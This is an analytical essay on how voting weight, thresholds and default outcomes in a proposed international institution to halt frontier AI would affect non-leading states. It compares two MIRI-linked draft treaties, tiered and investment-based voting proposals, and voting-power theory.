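# Voting Weight and Voice for Non-Leading States in an Institution That Halts Frontier AI

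## What a halt institution decides and who would vote in it

A halt regime is an international agreement, with its institutions, that forbids AI development beyond a set limit until stated conditions are met. Supporters fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would escape human control and might kill everyone. No halt regime exists yet, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has published a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and supervise any run above 10²². The paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The agreement would also move every cluster of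 more than 16 top-end AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

Numerical limits like these become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. If that trend continued through the halt, then after two years a still-legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The restrictions on research should slow the trend, though nobody can say by how much. A treaty text can't lower the limit by itself, so someone needs the authority to do it.

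A decision-maker is even more necessary for ending the halt. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) with years of success, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. No instrument measures either condition, so some group of states has to decide from the evidence whether they have been met, and other states will have reasons to want a different answer.

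### The decisions

International organisations commonly divide their work between an assembly of all members and a smaller council that makes operating decisions. The rows below mostly follow the articles in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Admission and lifting the halt have separate rows because they raise separate questions about who votes.

| Decision | What the members settle | Pace | What a non-leading state has at stake |
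|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the limits | Training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that triggers monitoring, the scope of restricted research | Routine, but days in an emergency | Whether its firms and universities can continue their work |
| Order a challenge inspection | Whether inspectors enter a site because another member suspects a violation | Days | Intrusion at home, and the chance to have a leading state inspected |
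| Judge a violation | Whether a breach occurred, and the response, from extra monitoring to sanctions | Days to weeks | Equal treatment with the leading states |
| Set the budget | The total and each member's share | Yearly | Its dues, and any influence that comes with paying |
| Appoint the chief inspector | Who runs the technical staff | Every few years | An impartial inspectorate |
| Admit members | Who joins, and on what terms | Occasional | Access to AI chips |
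| Amend the agreement | The treaty's basic terms, voting rules included | Rare | Whether the terms on which it joined will last |
| Lift the halt | Whether the conditions hold, and what becomes legal | Once or in stages, perhaps after decades | Its exposure to the danger, and its place when development restarts |

Admission matters more here than in most organisations, because Scher and colleagues would deny outsiders the chips that could lead to superintelligence. The pace column also matters, because a state that is hiding a data centre gains from every week of debate, whereas a vote on lifting the halt can wait a year with little harm, at least if the danger is as large as the halt's supporters believe. For emergencies, Scher and colleagues would let the chief inspector act alone to change a limit for thirty days, but the members would still have to vote at the end of that period.

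### Leading and non-leading states

A leading state is one whose developers work at the AI frontier, currently the United States and China. Every other member is a non-leading state. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, the two leading states can start a halt without other states, but they can't sustain one for decades without them.

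Non-leading states have little in common apart from their distance from the frontier. Some supply things that the leaders cannot easily replace. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes. NVIDIA is American, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. The Netherlands could therefore do more to help or hinder a halt than many far larger countries. Taiwan is one of the world's most important suppliers, but it might not get a seat at all because it is not a UN member and China claims it as territory.

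Other states, such as France with Mistral, have AI developers that are behind the frontier. A halt would keep these states behind the leaders, so their governments would want a say in how long it lasts. India and Brazil matter more as large markets, with many users and engineers and room for data centres. States with almost no AI industry have little to give up today, but someone could still hide chips on their territory, and they share the danger if the halt fails. There are also many of these states, which would give them a lot of influence under some voting rules and almost none under others.

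A voting rule can favor non-leading states as a group without helping most of them. For example, extra votes for chip suppliers would help the Netherlands but not Malawi.

### Four models

Existing organisations offer four ways to share out the votes.

- The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial distress, gives each member votes mainly in proportion to its quota, a figure that tracks the size of its economy. A halt regime could build its quota from money paid in, computing capacity or anything else that the members agree to count.
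- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Elected members hold the remaining seats, and each seat carries one vote.
- The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote, whatever its size or wealth. In a halt regime with wide membership, this would put the two leading states in a tiny minority.
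- Parity between donors and recipients gives two groups the same total of votes, however many members each group has. The World Bank's investment insurer, MIGA, balances developed and developing countries in this way, according to a research group's informal survey, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

### Voting weight and voting power

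A member's voting weight is its share of all votes. The threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass, and a supermajority is any threshold above one half, such as two-thirds or 85%. The threshold determines the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. At 85%, any group with more than 15% of the votes can block a proposal.

Voting weight is easy to read off a list, and negotiators tend to fight over it, but it is a poor guide to influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) defines a winning coalition as a set of members who can pass a proposal together, and calls a member decisive if the coalition would lose without that member. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote are each decisive in only one winning coalition, the one each forms with the 50-vote member,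 so they have equal influence by this measure.

| Members in favour | Votes | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Passes; only the 50 is decisive | Passes; the 50 and the 49 are decisive |
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Passes; both are decisive | Passes; both are decisive |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Passes; both are decisive | Fails |
| 49 and 1 | 50 | Fails | Fails |

If three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51, the member with 50 is decisive in three winning coalitions and the other two are decisive in one each. By this measure, the member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with 1.

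The Penrose-Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, divides the number of coalitions in which a member is decisive by the number in which it could have been. The second number is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n members, or 4 here, so the results are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Napel shows that if all coalitions are equally likely, a member's chance of getting the outcome it votes for is one half plus half its index. That is 7/8 for the largest member and 5/8 for each of the others.

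If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, and the weights stay the same, the smallest member loses all its power, and the member with 49 votes becomes as powerful as the member with 50. A negotiator who wins a good weight but ignores the threshold may therefore end up with no power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) observes that the threshold is also often easier to change than the weights, which usually depend on other agreements or on economic data. For the IMF's Board of Governors, the study finds the smallest gap between quotas and voting power at a threshold of 58% or 60%.

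Something close to the 52-vote case happened to Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, which took some decisions by weighted vote from 1958 to 1972. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Leech and Leech (2003), in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, point out that Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Luxembourg could therefore never change the result of a weighted vote during that period, although it kept a veto on the many matters that required unanimity.

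These indices treat each member's vote as an independent coin toss. That is a weakness when the vote is on a halt, because a state that relies on Washington for its defence or on Beijing for its trade does not vote independently. Napel accepts that alliances may outweigh the formal rules in any given vote. The indices help compare voting rules and forecast very little about how members will vote.

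IMF members prefer consensus and seldom count votes, but Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, argues that voting weights still matter because members already know how a vote would go and bargain accordingly. This seems right, and it would apply more strongly to a body whose members distrust one another.

### What a high threshold costs

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, describe a trade-off in setting the voting threshold. A higher threshold raises decision costs, which are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough support, because more states must agree. It also lowers exploitation costs, which are the losses a decision imposes on members who voted against it, because a majority can outvote fewer members.

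In the three-member example, the members can divide between yes and no in eight ways. A proposal passes in three of these with a threshold of 51, in two with a threshold of 52, and in only one if unanimity is required.

A powerful state may see a high threshold as an easy way to protect itself. The American planners of the IMF did. In 1943 they proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which the United States could block alone with its 33% of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, warned that smaller countries could combine to block American proposals under the same rule. Leech later agreed with Keynes, calculating that the IMF's present 85% rule severely limits what the organisation can do and leaves the United States with little power beyond its veto. Leading states drafting a halt should expect the same, since any threshold that lets one of them block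 alone will also let some group of other members block.

There is still a serious case for high thresholds, because no police force makes a sovereign state obey a vote it has lost. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model voting without outside enforcement and find that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Many organisations soften majority rule by letting unhappy members leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states treat a right of exit as insurance against later exploitation. In the organisations they studied, founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously.

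A halt can't make it easy for states to protect themselves by leaving, because one state that leaves and restarts training could undo the whole arrangement. The MIRI draft therefore requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal and allows the other members to strip the departing state of the means to build superintelligence. Because leaving is so hard, a non-leading state has to look to the voting rules for protection.

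The trade-off also omits the damage from blocked proposals, which in a halt regime can be as great as the damage from proposals that pass. Exploitation costs, as Posner and Sykes use the term, come only from proposals that pass. But if a high threshold lets a leading state block an inspection of its own data centre, the suspect is protected and everyone else is worse off.

### Legitimacy and paralysis

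Whether states obey a vote they have lost depends partly on whether they see the body that held it as legitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of the term. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A council of two leading states might have an excellent case for the limits it sets and still convince no other state. The demands other states have made at the UN are evidence only about legitimacy in the sociological sense.

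Members who believe an institution is legitimate have a reason to follow its rules even when they think a rule is mistaken. Under a halt, they would need that reason constantly. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so every limit will look wrong to some member, who must comply anyway. Self-interest and fear can also hold a regime together, but Buchanan and Keohane expect moral support to be more stable, since interests shift and threats are not always credible.

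They set a moderate standard for the right to rule. The consent of governments is not enough for them, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. But they do not require an international body to meet the democratic standards of a state. On this view, a ratified treaty is not enough to make a halt council legitimate, but the council can be legitimate even if its members have unequal votes.

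Paralysis is the failure to take a decision that is necessary for the halt, whoever causes it. A leading state can paralyse the regime by vetoing an inspection, and so can a hundred small states that refuse to pass a budget until they get cheaper access to AI. Voting down a bad proposal is not paralysis, because the proposal was not necessary for the halt. Members will often disagree about whether a decision is necessary. A state that blocks a lower training limit will say the lower limit is unnecessary, and it may be sincere, because no one knows much about how much training makes an AI system dangerous.

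## What published halt drafts give non-leading states

People linked to MIRI published two halt drafts in the autumn of 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November. The two drafts share much of their wording on chips, research and inspections, but they divide decision-making power in nearly opposite ways.

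| Matter | September treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | All members, one vote each | None, only a review conference every three years |
| Council | 15 seats: five permanent, ten elected | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Council votes | One per member, mostly by majority | Consensus |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
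| Chief inspector | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Training limits | Technical staff propose, the council approves by majority | Technical staff propose, either leading state can veto |
| Budget | All members pay, the assembly adopts it | Council members pay, the council adopts it |
| Amendments | Any one member can block | The council alone decides |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice | Twelve months' notice |

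### The September treaty

The assembly in the September treaty sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen council members, with seats for different regions of the world. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. These five have vetoes in the Security Council, but on the treaty's council each has one vote, like every elected member. Their only privilege is that they hold their seats without election.

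The table below assumes that all fifteen members vote. The treaty doesn't specify whether appointing a chief inspector requires two-thirds of the whole council or only of those voting.

| Decision | Votes needed | Elected members needed if all five permanent members agree | Elected members needed if all five object | Smallest group that can vote it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
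| Approve a new training limit | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Appoint or recall the chief inspector | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Exempt an activity from the limits | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The ten elected members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members objected, because an inspection needs only eight votes. If all ten agree, they can also choose the chief inspector. A simple majority can rule that a member has broken the treaty and require it to give up AI hardware, so on paper eight states without an AI industry could require this of the United States.

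The quorum rule weakens this power somewhat. Ten of the fifteen members must take part before the council can decide anything, so six absences are enough to stop it. Suppose the five permanent members and one elected ally oppose an inspection. They would lose a vote nine to six, but they can prevent the vote by staying away, which leaves only nine members. Six elected members could do the same. This looks like an oversight, and a drafter could fix it by dropping the quorum for inspections, since the required majority of eight already ensures that more than half the council agrees.

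Under the inspection article, the state being inspected must also approve the members of the inspection team, and the November agreement keeps this requirement. The technical staff must maintain lists of inspectors whom states have approved in advance, but a state that approves nobody could still delay an inspection after losing the vote on it. Both drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year on any one member's territory. The cap is the same for the United States as for a country with a single data centre, so it mostly protects states with many sites.

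Non-leading states would hold thirteen of the fifteen seats, since Russia, Britain and France are not leading states in AI. But the permanent seats follow permanent membership of the Security Council, which has little to do with AI. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all important to the chip supply chain, would have to win elections to get a seat.

Most small states would rarely sit on the council. Elected members serve two years, and five seats open each year. If the treaty had as many members as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191, the 186 members without a permanent seat would each serve once every 37 years on average. Many would never serve during a halt of two or three decades.

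Between turns on the council, non-leading states would be represented in the assembly. Its most important power is electing council members, because a stable assembly majority could replace all ten elected members within two years, as long as it respected the regional shares. Its other powers are weaker. The assembly can revise the treaty's technical annexes only when the council recommends it, and it has no direct vote on the training limits. The treaty sets the assembly's quorum at a majority of members but doesn't specify how many votes a proposal needs. If a majority of those present were enough, 49 of the 191 members, about a quarter, could pass a budget at a meeting of 96.

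One clause on exemptions also needs fixing. It takes ten votes to exempt a use such as medical AI from the training limits, but only eight to raise the limit for everybody. A majority too small to pass an exemption could ask the technical staff to propose a general increase, which is more dangerous.

### The November agreement

Scher and colleagues drop the assembly and reduce the council to two members. They argue that any agreement needs both the United States and China, so its decision-making should reflect this. They also argue that a body responds faster when fewer states have to agree to change the rules, and that the leading states would give up as little autonomy as possible and keep all of their existing intelligence work. They do not rule out a larger council. They expect it would include states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, and they leave the choice of states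 to negotiation.

Under consensus, though, each new member makes agreement harder, because it gets a veto over the decisions of both the council and the technical body. With two members voting yes or no, a proposal passes in one of four possible combinations of votes, compared with one of 32 when there are five members. The Netherlands would gain a great deal from a seat on those terms, which is why the two leading states might be reluctant to offer one. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has many members with one vote each.

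The same rule lets either leading state block an inspection of itself. Suppose China has evidence of a hidden American data centre and requests a challenge inspection. The council must approve by consensus, and the inspection article doesn't exclude the suspected state from the decision, so the United States can refuse. Either state can also block an inspection of an ally. If both suspect Brazil, they can approve an inspection there by themselves, because Brazil has no vote.

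Article X of the agreement tries to make up for this with a second channel. The United States and China each run a verification effort that builds on their intelligence services, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. A separate article requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at any facility where a training run above 10²² FLOP is planned. If a leading state vetoed an inspection, its rival would therefore still be watching it closely and could treat the veto itself as a warning.

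This is decent compensation for the two states that have it. It works best at declared sites, where inspectors and sensors are already in place. Challenge inspections matter most for undeclared sites, where the rival would have only satellites, informants and spies. Scher and colleagues point to missile treaties between Washington and Moscow in which each side verified the other's compliance. Those treaties were bilateral, so they don't show how to reassure third states.

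Article X gives a non-leading state much less. The state may use whatever satellites or other intelligence it has, and it may request an inspection, but it has no right to the technical body's files. The September treaty gives such states more. It keeps information about declared training confidential until the agency finds a violation, and then requires the agency to give every member enough evidence to judge for itself.

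The November agreement also gives the leading states direct control over AI work in other countries. Every training run above 10²² FLOP requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either may refuse or demand changes. A run of that size takes about a week on sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The French company Mistral and any university with a cluster of that size would therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing for quite modest work. Under the September treaty, the developer's government reports the run to the agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend the wait.

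The technical body must also approve every transfer of AI chips, even between two members, and each leading state can veto its decisions. So China could block a shipment from South Korea to India, and the United States could block one to Brazil. The agreement lists remote shut-off as a possible verification method, which would let the council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

Non-leading states may still raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend the review conferences. The council may invite states of its choosing to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they don't vote. In both drafts, each member also sends a representative to the division that classifies dangerous research, which could be useful for a country with many AI researchers. However, neither draft gives the division a voting rule, and in the November agreement either leading state can veto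 its decisions.

Scher and colleagues don't rely on these rights to persuade anyone to join. They expect most governments to join because they come to fear superintelligence, because membership brings security and access to AI infrastructure, or because the two leading states press them, with sanctions if necessary. That may be enough to get states to sign, but if Buchanan and Keohane are right that moral support is steadier than interest or fear, it's a weaker basis for decades of compliance.

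Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. This would avoid a dispute over Taiwan's status, but Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would have duties under the agreement and no vote.

### Paying, amending and leaving

The drafts tie money to votes differently. Under the September treaty, every member pays dues on a scale derived from the UN's budget scale, and the council sets the minimum and maximum shares. The assembly adopts the budget, with one vote per state. The largest contributors could be heavily outvoted, and one that lost could stop paying, because Article III contains no penalty for withholding dues.

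Under the November agreement, only council members pay, on a scale they set themselves. Non-leading states owe nothing to the regular budget, but they also can't pressure the council by withholding money.

The rules on amendments differ even more. Any member can propose an amendment to the September treaty, but a third of the members must support considering it and every member must accept it. If the council recommends the change, members who don't respond within 90 days are counted as accepting it, but a single rejection still defeats it. Because changes to the voting rules also need an amendment, Malawi could veto any attempt to take away its vote in the assembly, and France could veto any attempt to take away its permanent seat. The initial voting rules would probably last as long as the treaty.

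Under the November agreement, the council can amend any part of the text by consensus. It must circulate its proposals with an explanation, but members outside the council cannot vote on them. A state might join expecting to use AI chips for medicine, and the two leading states could then rewrite that article. Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because short-term pressure on one leading state isn't enough to loosen the limits. But if both leading states wanted to resume the race, they could end the halt without the other members' consent.

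The September treaty is less clear about how a halt ends. It has no expiry date, and a formal repeal would presumably need every member's consent. But eight council votes are enough to approve a higher training limit if the technical staff propose one. The treaty reserves "fundamental revisions" for amendments without explaining what counts as fundamental. A tenfold increase in the limit might be an adjustment, whereas a millionfold increase would effectively end the halt. A drafter would need to set a numerical threshold between the two, above which all members should decide instead of the council.

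The drafts nearly agree on withdrawal. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During its twelve months' notice, it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country with almost no AI industry would lose little beyond future access, but the Netherlands or South Korea would have to dismantle a major industry. Some of the states with the most leverage over a halt would therefore also find it hardest to leave.

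The November agreement has council members supervise a state's withdrawal alongside the technical body. If a leading state gives notice, its rival helps supervise, but neither Article III nor Article XV removes the departing state from the council. The departing state could therefore keep vetoing inspections of itself during the twelve months after it gives notice, when other states would most want to inspect it.

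A state that leaves also remains exposed to force. Both drafts permit any member to take "protective actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. The leading states could strike almost anywhere, but few other states could strike a distant data centre. Under the September treaty, a majority of the council can rule afterwards that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. Under the November agreement, such a ruling against a leading state would need that state's consent. This may matter more than any training limit to a government deciding whether to join.

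### Votes by tier and by investment

Other proposals for governing advanced AI try to give the leading states extra weight without a council of two. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a body under UN auspices and a moratorium on unauthorised work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The body would also coordinate an international AGI research programme, so the proposal is only partly a halt.

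Its assembly would sort states into three tiers. States with advanced AI get 100 base votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. Second-tier states get 50 each, plus more for population, and third-tier states get 25 each. Companies and civil society groups share another 200. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all weighted votes. A smaller council also decides by qualified majority, with no vetoes.

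The base votes favour small states far more than the tiers suggest. If there are again 191 members, with two in the top tier, 39 in the middle and 150 at the bottom, the base votes total 6,100, including the 200 for companies and civil society. The two leading states together hold 200 votes, or 3.3%, and the bottom tier holds 3,750, or 61%. Christoph gives no formula for the additional votes, and with a membership this wide the balance of voting power depends almost entirely on that formula.

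Christoph also caps the voting power of any member or coalition at 40% of the total. Taken literally, this cap makes the assembly unable to act, since the members who vote for a proposal are a coalition and need more than half. Presumably Christoph means a standing alliance, but one with 40% could still block every critical decision, because slightly over a third can defeat a two-thirds vote. The cap would have to be no higher than one third to prevent blocking as well as domination.

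Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) ties votes to investment. It follows the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites and weighted its members' votes by their financial stakes. The paper proposes joint development of AGI and eventually superintelligence, which a halt would forbid. But members would also ban frontier training outside the project, so they would face many of the same decisions about limits, compliance and membership as a halting institution.

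The United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that respect the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a major decision.

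The smaller founders could easily lose that protection. Forethought's draft treaty text keeps the requirement that major decisions win two-thirds of the votes, but leaves out the count of founders. Companies may also buy equity without getting votes, and Forethought leaves open whether their shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone.

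The figures are worse for poorer countries. The plan would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among 190 countries, giving each less than 0.03% of the equity, and would divide the other half by population. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to share any control with other governments.

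The smaller founders' strongest protection in this plan is physical. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. For a halt, Scher and colleagues mention the similar option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries where other members could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A non-leading state that hosted this infrastructure would have leverage even without a vote on the council.

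### Why leading states would ask for a veto

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains why leading states would resist a council like the one in the September treaty. The paper studies AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules on the chip's use. States would have to approve each update to the rules. An update would need either the signature of every member of a small group of "approvers", which gives each a veto, or *k* of *n* votes.

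They object to *k*-of-*n* voting because the other states could combine against a leading state that lacks the votes to block. Those states could, for example, pass a rule that slows a type of chip that few of them use. The motive might be a political quarrel or the hope of forcing the leading state to share its technology. A leading state would foresee this and try to negotiate a veto. Blocking a decision takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie state. Under the September treaty, for example, the permanent members hold five of the fifteen votes, and the other ten members can still appoint a chief inspector without them.

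The argument is a serious problem for the September treaty, in which the United States and China hold two of the fifteen votes. A lower training limit has little effect on a state without AI developers, so a council full of such states could keep lowering it against the leaders' interests. Aarne and Petrie do see a benefit in letting a large majority overrule a single state, because it guards against one state becoming too powerful. They think states might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be overruled. The United States and China have little reason to be uncertain about this, because their lead in AI is obvious.

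Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a drawback of vetoes. If every approver must sign, the one most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for all, because it can block anything stricter. They suggest that the smaller states share one signature with the same force as a leading state's. As a bloc, those states would be far stronger than in the November agreement. How much each state gained would depend on how the bloc voted internally, which Aarne and Petrie don't specify.

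But their examples all concern new rules. An order to inspect a building doesn't slow anyone's chips or force anyone to share technology. It can expose secrets or turn into harassment, but both drafts already limit those risks through the yearly cap and the approval of inspectors. The fear of hostile coalitions is therefore a good reason to let leading states veto the limits, but a much weaker one to let them veto inspections of themselves.

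## Choosing what happens when a vote fails

A veto stops a proposal, but its effect on the halt depends on the default outcome, which applies when a vote fails or none is held. Suppose a council of fifteen needs ten votes for important decisions, so any six members can block one. If the halt continues until members vote to lift it, those six can preserve it even if the other nine want it lifted. If a tighter training limit lapses unless members confirm it, the same six can weaken the halt by withholding their votes.

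The choice of default matters as much in a large assembly. If 191 states could lift a halt by a two-thirds vote, any 64 of them could keep it in place indefinitely. If the halt instead expired every ten years unless two-thirds voted to renew it, any 64 could end it. An expiry date would reassure governments that fear a permanent restriction, but it would also give a minority of states a regular chance to end the halt.

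### What deadlock does to each decision

The second column below follows the two MIRI-linked drafts where they have a rule, and otherwise describes what would happen if the treaty left the matter open.

| Decision | What deadlock does | Whom it favours | A safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the limits | The old limit stays while training becomes more efficient | States with strong AI developers | The limit falls with measured progress unless members vote to hold it |
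| Order a challenge inspection | Inspectors stay out | The suspected state | The inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it |
| Judge a violation | The accused faces no consequences | The accused and its allies | Extra monitoring continues until members decide |
| Set the budget | Inspectors run out of money | States that want weak inspections or a bargaining chip | Last year's budget continues |
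| Appoint the chief inspector | The post falls vacant | States that fear inspection | A deputy serves until members agree |
| Admit members | The applicant stays out and gets no AI chips | Members that compete with the applicant | The applicant joins once it accepts inspections, unless a large majority objects |
| Amend the agreement | The original terms stand | Whoever did well in the first negotiation | The same |
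| Lift the halt | The halt continues | States that fear superintelligence most, and today's leaders | The same |

Deadlock reliably protects the halt only in the last row. Even there, it disadvantages some non-leading states, because a halt that nobody can lift keeps France, for example, behind the United States.

Both drafts give the chief inspector a four-year term, renewable once, but Article III in each has no rule for a vacancy. The technical staff propose new limits through the chief inspector, and only the chief inspector can change a limit in an emergency. Under the November agreement, either leading state could therefore freeze the limits by rejecting every candidate for the post. Having a deputy serve until the council agrees on a candidate would remove most of the incentive to do this.

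Article III of both drafts lacks a fallback for a failed budget vote. The obvious fix is to continue last year's budget, but this would weaken non-leading states. Under the September treaty, the assembly's control of the budget is one of the few ways small states can put pressure on the council, and they would lose most of that pressure if funding continued after a failed vote.

The November agreement already has some cautious defaults. Scher and colleagues would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so a new technique stays forbidden until the technical body adds it. Each such run would also need American and Chinese approval, which is another cautious default. These defaults apply to developers, however, while the council's defaults are permissive. A disagreement between Washington and Beijing would stop a French company's training run, but it would also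 stop an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre.

### The thirty-day rule

Both drafts let the chief inspector make emergency changes to the training limits, the chip cluster size that triggers monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that greatly reduces the compute needed for training, and the chief inspector cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can restore the old limit a month later by refusing to approve the change. Under the September treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus, then decides by a majority of members present and voting. The old limit returns if the vote is tied or if six absences leave the council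 without a quorum.

A month is long enough for a council to meet and study the evidence. But a state that dislikes the change has little reason to look for a compromise, since it gets its way if nothing happens.

A drafter could reverse the default, so that a tighter limit stays in force until the council votes to cancel it. In the November agreement, both leading states would then have to agree to cancel, so the more cautious of the two would decide. In the September treaty, cancelling would take eight votes if all fifteen members voted. Reversing the default would give one official a great deal of power, and the leading states would probably demand more control over that official's appointment in exchange.

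The reversal should cover only tighter limits, and loosening a limit should require a vote beforehand. The rule in both drafts applies to any time-sensitive change, and a chief inspector might argue that a looser limit is urgent, for instance to train a system that defends against cyberattacks. A mistaken tightening sets developers back some months, but a mistaken loosening could let someone train a dangerous model that would still exist after the limit was restored on day 31.

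The drafts also leave gaps around the rule. Neither draft's Article III stops the chief inspector from announcing the same change again on day 31. Scher and colleagues also let the technical body pause a whole class of training runs indefinitely if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Pausing every run above 10²³ FLOP would have much the same effect as lowering the limit. The agreement doesn't make clear whether a leading state could use its veto over the technical body during the thirty days. If the treaty doesn't settle these points, members will be arguing about them during an emergency.

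### How fast a fixed limit weakens

A council can also weaken the halt gradually by leaving its limits unchanged. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after *t* years a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a model that would have taken 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start. They note that the size at which clusters need monitoring, initially 16 H100 chips, would have to shrink at the same rate.

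| Years without a change | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves, in today's FLOP | Limit that would hold capability steady | Cluster size that would hold it steady, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs nobody's approval, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. So even a council that never deadlocked couldn't rely on lowering the limits forever. This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research into more efficient training.

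If the research ban held the yearly gain to 1.3-fold, a fixed limit would take more than eight years to weaken ninefold, compared with two years at the threefold rate. The threefold rate is an average of past progress, and the true rate without a ban could be higher. If it were fivefold, the limit would after two years permit training that once took 25 × 10²⁴ operations, and unmonitored runs would match today's limit in under three years.

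Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold. At the average rate of threefold a year, a fixed limit weakens by only about 9% in thirty days, so members can debate routine updates for a month with little harm. A discovery on the scale of the transformer would weaken the limit as much as nearly two years of average progress, as soon as developers adopted it. The thirty-day rule is well suited to such a discovery, as long as the new limit stays in force after the thirtieth day.

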